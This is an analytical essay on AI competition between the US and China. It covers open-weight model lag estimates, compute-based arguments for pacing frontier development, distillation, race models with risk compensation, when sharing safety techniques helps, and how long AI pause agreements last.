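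*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

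Other estimates are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the leading American companies were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors. These estimates use different tests and compare different models, so a range of three to nine months is probably more useful than any one of them. They also compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The true lead would then be longer, but only the company itself could use the extra time unless it gave others access.

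Closed models' lead over open-weight models in cyberattacks has been shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI did not expect this result to show whether open models would soon match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that model significantly weaker than the latest frontier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open model was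 six to seven months behind on cyber abilities, so the gap may have stopped closing.

These leads are shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. By one estimate, a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If both used equally good methods and their compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the Chinese company would be about 16 months behind, or 11 months at fourfold growth. Most measured gaps are much shorter. This may be partly because companies spend only some of their compute on the models they release, but the short leads also suggest that good ideas don't stay exclusive to the leader for long.

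### The compute advantage argument

The 3.5-fold estimate comes from Parrack (2026), an October essay for the research organization Forethought titled *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances. Parrack argues that the United States could do this and keep its real advantage over China, which is about nine times as much compute rather than a few months' lead in research.

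Since both experiments and AI researchers run on chips, Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI. This is almost exactly the square root of 3.5, the same diminishing return that Gan assumed. The United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use some of the rest for safety and security. It could also devote twice as much compute as China to research and still have plenty left for safety.

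The United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several AI defenders for every attacker China could deploy. Parrack considers what would happen if China put half its compute into research. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, an American company could match that research with half a unit. That would leave the United States 8.5 units for other uses, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. If five American companies each matched the research separately, the United States would still have 13 times as much left as China.

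Parrack adds that pacing may not slow American companies much. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. It would also give companies time to protect their models and methods from theft, since a research lead is worth little if another country can quickly steal it.

Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If America's nine units were divided equally among five companies, each would have 1.8 units, compared with one for a single Chinese project. By the square-root rule, each company's research would be only about a third faster than China's. America would still have a nine-to-one advantage in the number of AI workers in its economy, but that advantage would do much less to keep any one company ahead.

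Another objection is that export controls on chips might fail while the United States was slowing down, and the argument depends on its compute advantage lasting. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the compute it counted and China 12%, a little over six to one, and Wang put the ratio at about seven to one. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, describes a possible 2028 in which Chinese companies catch up because the United States has left loopholes in its controls.

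Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a country six months behind a leader that stops completely. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, or only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. This supports Parrack's emphasis on compute, but it also shows how quickly the case for pacing would weaken if the controls failed.

The remaining objection is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead. In Gan's model, a leader that advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research loses the lead unless it finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead leaves less time to react later, because the follower keeps accumulating compute. American officials would also have to judge the gap partly from released models, which might not reflect a Chinese project's true progress.

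### Do slower leaders leave less to copy?

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They would also have less advanced models and algorithms to steal.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, say that people should instead ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own compute, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and purchases of training tasks. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a great deal and would be relatively easy to reduce.

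Gan turns the same idea into an equation:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% of the gap to the leader

Copying supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at the start of Gan's scenario. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so copying contributes half as much once half the gap has closed. The follower therefore takes 12 months to close a gap that the leader opened in six.

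Gan chose the equation's numbers to fit the AI Futures Project's judgment that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a halted leader, so the 81% is not a measurement of Chinese AI. If copying contributes less, the follower relies more on its own research and catches up sooner. The short leads in published models are some evidence that copying matters, but clever use of limited compute, as with DeepSeek-V3, could also explain them.

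### When a close race is safer

A longer lead gives the leader time to prepare, which has made it look safer so far, but a model of races between states gives a less reassuring result. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes two states racing to be the first to use a powerful new technology. Both gradually learn more about it, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up or overtake. At each stage, a state can wait or use a more or less capable version of the technology. A more capable version improves its odds of winning but raises the chance of an accident that would harm both states.

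The danger depends partly on enmity, which is how much each state dreads the other's victory. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind has almost no chance of winning, that state doesn't cut corners on safety, and the shared risk is lower than it would be if it caught up. But if enmity is high and the state behind is fairly close, it may cut corners because that is its only way to win, and the leader may then take more risks too. In that case, the shared risk falls if the state behind catches up.

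Stafford and colleagues compare competition between developers to a running race. Runners who are neck and neck have good reason not to cheat if they might get caught, and runners who are far behind have given up. A runner slightly behind has the strongest reason to cheat by cutting across the grass.

Their result complicates the case for protecting a lead of a few months. If the United States and China fear each other's victory enough, a lead of three to nine months might lead the follower to rush, while a lead too large to overcome would not. Parrack's plan to widen the American lead could therefore make the race more dangerous before making it safer. But nobody has measured how much either state fears the other's victory, or how far behind a state must be before it gives up. Stafford and colleagues also do not model the follower copying the leader.

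### Safety techniques that invite risk

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can increase risk, because a safer technology is more tempting to use, an effect they call risk compensation. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a state can use a cautious version of a technology, with a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster, or a reckless version, with a 70% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster. A disaster subtracts 200 points from the state's score, and the number of points it gains by winning depends on its enmity toward its rival. The state picks the version with the higher expected score.

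| Winning is worth | Effect of a safety technique on both versions | Cautious version's score | Reckless version's score | Chance of disaster in the version it picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 40 | 30 | 5% |
| 100 | Halves the danger | 45 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | Removes four fifths of the danger | 48 | 62 | 4% |
| 200 | None | 90 | 100 | 20% |
| 200 | Halves the danger | 95 | 120 | 10% |
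| 200 | Removes four fifths of the danger | 98 | 132 | 4% |

When winning is worth 100, a technique that halves the danger doubles the risk the state takes, because being reckless becomes worthwhile. In this example, any technique that removes between a third and three quarters of the danger increases the risk. A technique that removes more than three quarters reduces the risk, even though the state still becomes reckless. When winning is worth 200, the state is reckless from the start, so every improvement reduces the risk.

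Stafford and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a full model with two players. A safety improvement is more likely to help when enmity is greater, because the states were already taking the worst risks, but greater enmity never reduces the total risk.

### When to share a safety technique

Sharing a safety technique with a competitor is therefore most clearly worthwhile when the competitor will build and release its most capable model anyway. Companies in a close commercial race may be in this position. If one of them has an effective alignment method and its rival is about to release a dangerous model, sharing the method makes the rival's customers safer.

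Sharing a safety technique is riskier when a competitor is holding back for fear of an accident, because a partial fix might persuade it to go ahead. Sharing is also riskier when the technique makes models better products, as RLHF did, because the competitor gains capability as well as safety.

A test that reveals a danger should have a different effect from a technique that reduces one. In the table, the state knows exactly how dangerous each version is, but real developers often don't. If a company had assumed a 5% chance of disaster and a shared test shows that it is 20%, the reckless version looks worse and the company has more reason to wait. The test could still backfire if it misses faults and the company treats a pass as permission to go ahead.

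Protection also has to reach users before attackers can learn from it. Epoch AI's researchers found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could use a published fix to find the flaw while users who hadn't yet installed it were still vulnerable. As such models spread, software makers have more reason to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

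Countries that agree to pause AI have a stronger reason to share safety research. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's example, that time falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Each country therefore has less time to respond to cheating, and the monitoring needed to prevent it becomes more expensive.

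Gan calculates that such an agreement would remain worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. If both also committed to the same amount of safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last about 25 months, because each country would gain more by cooperating and less by breaking away. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the original agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. All of these durations depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain or lose.
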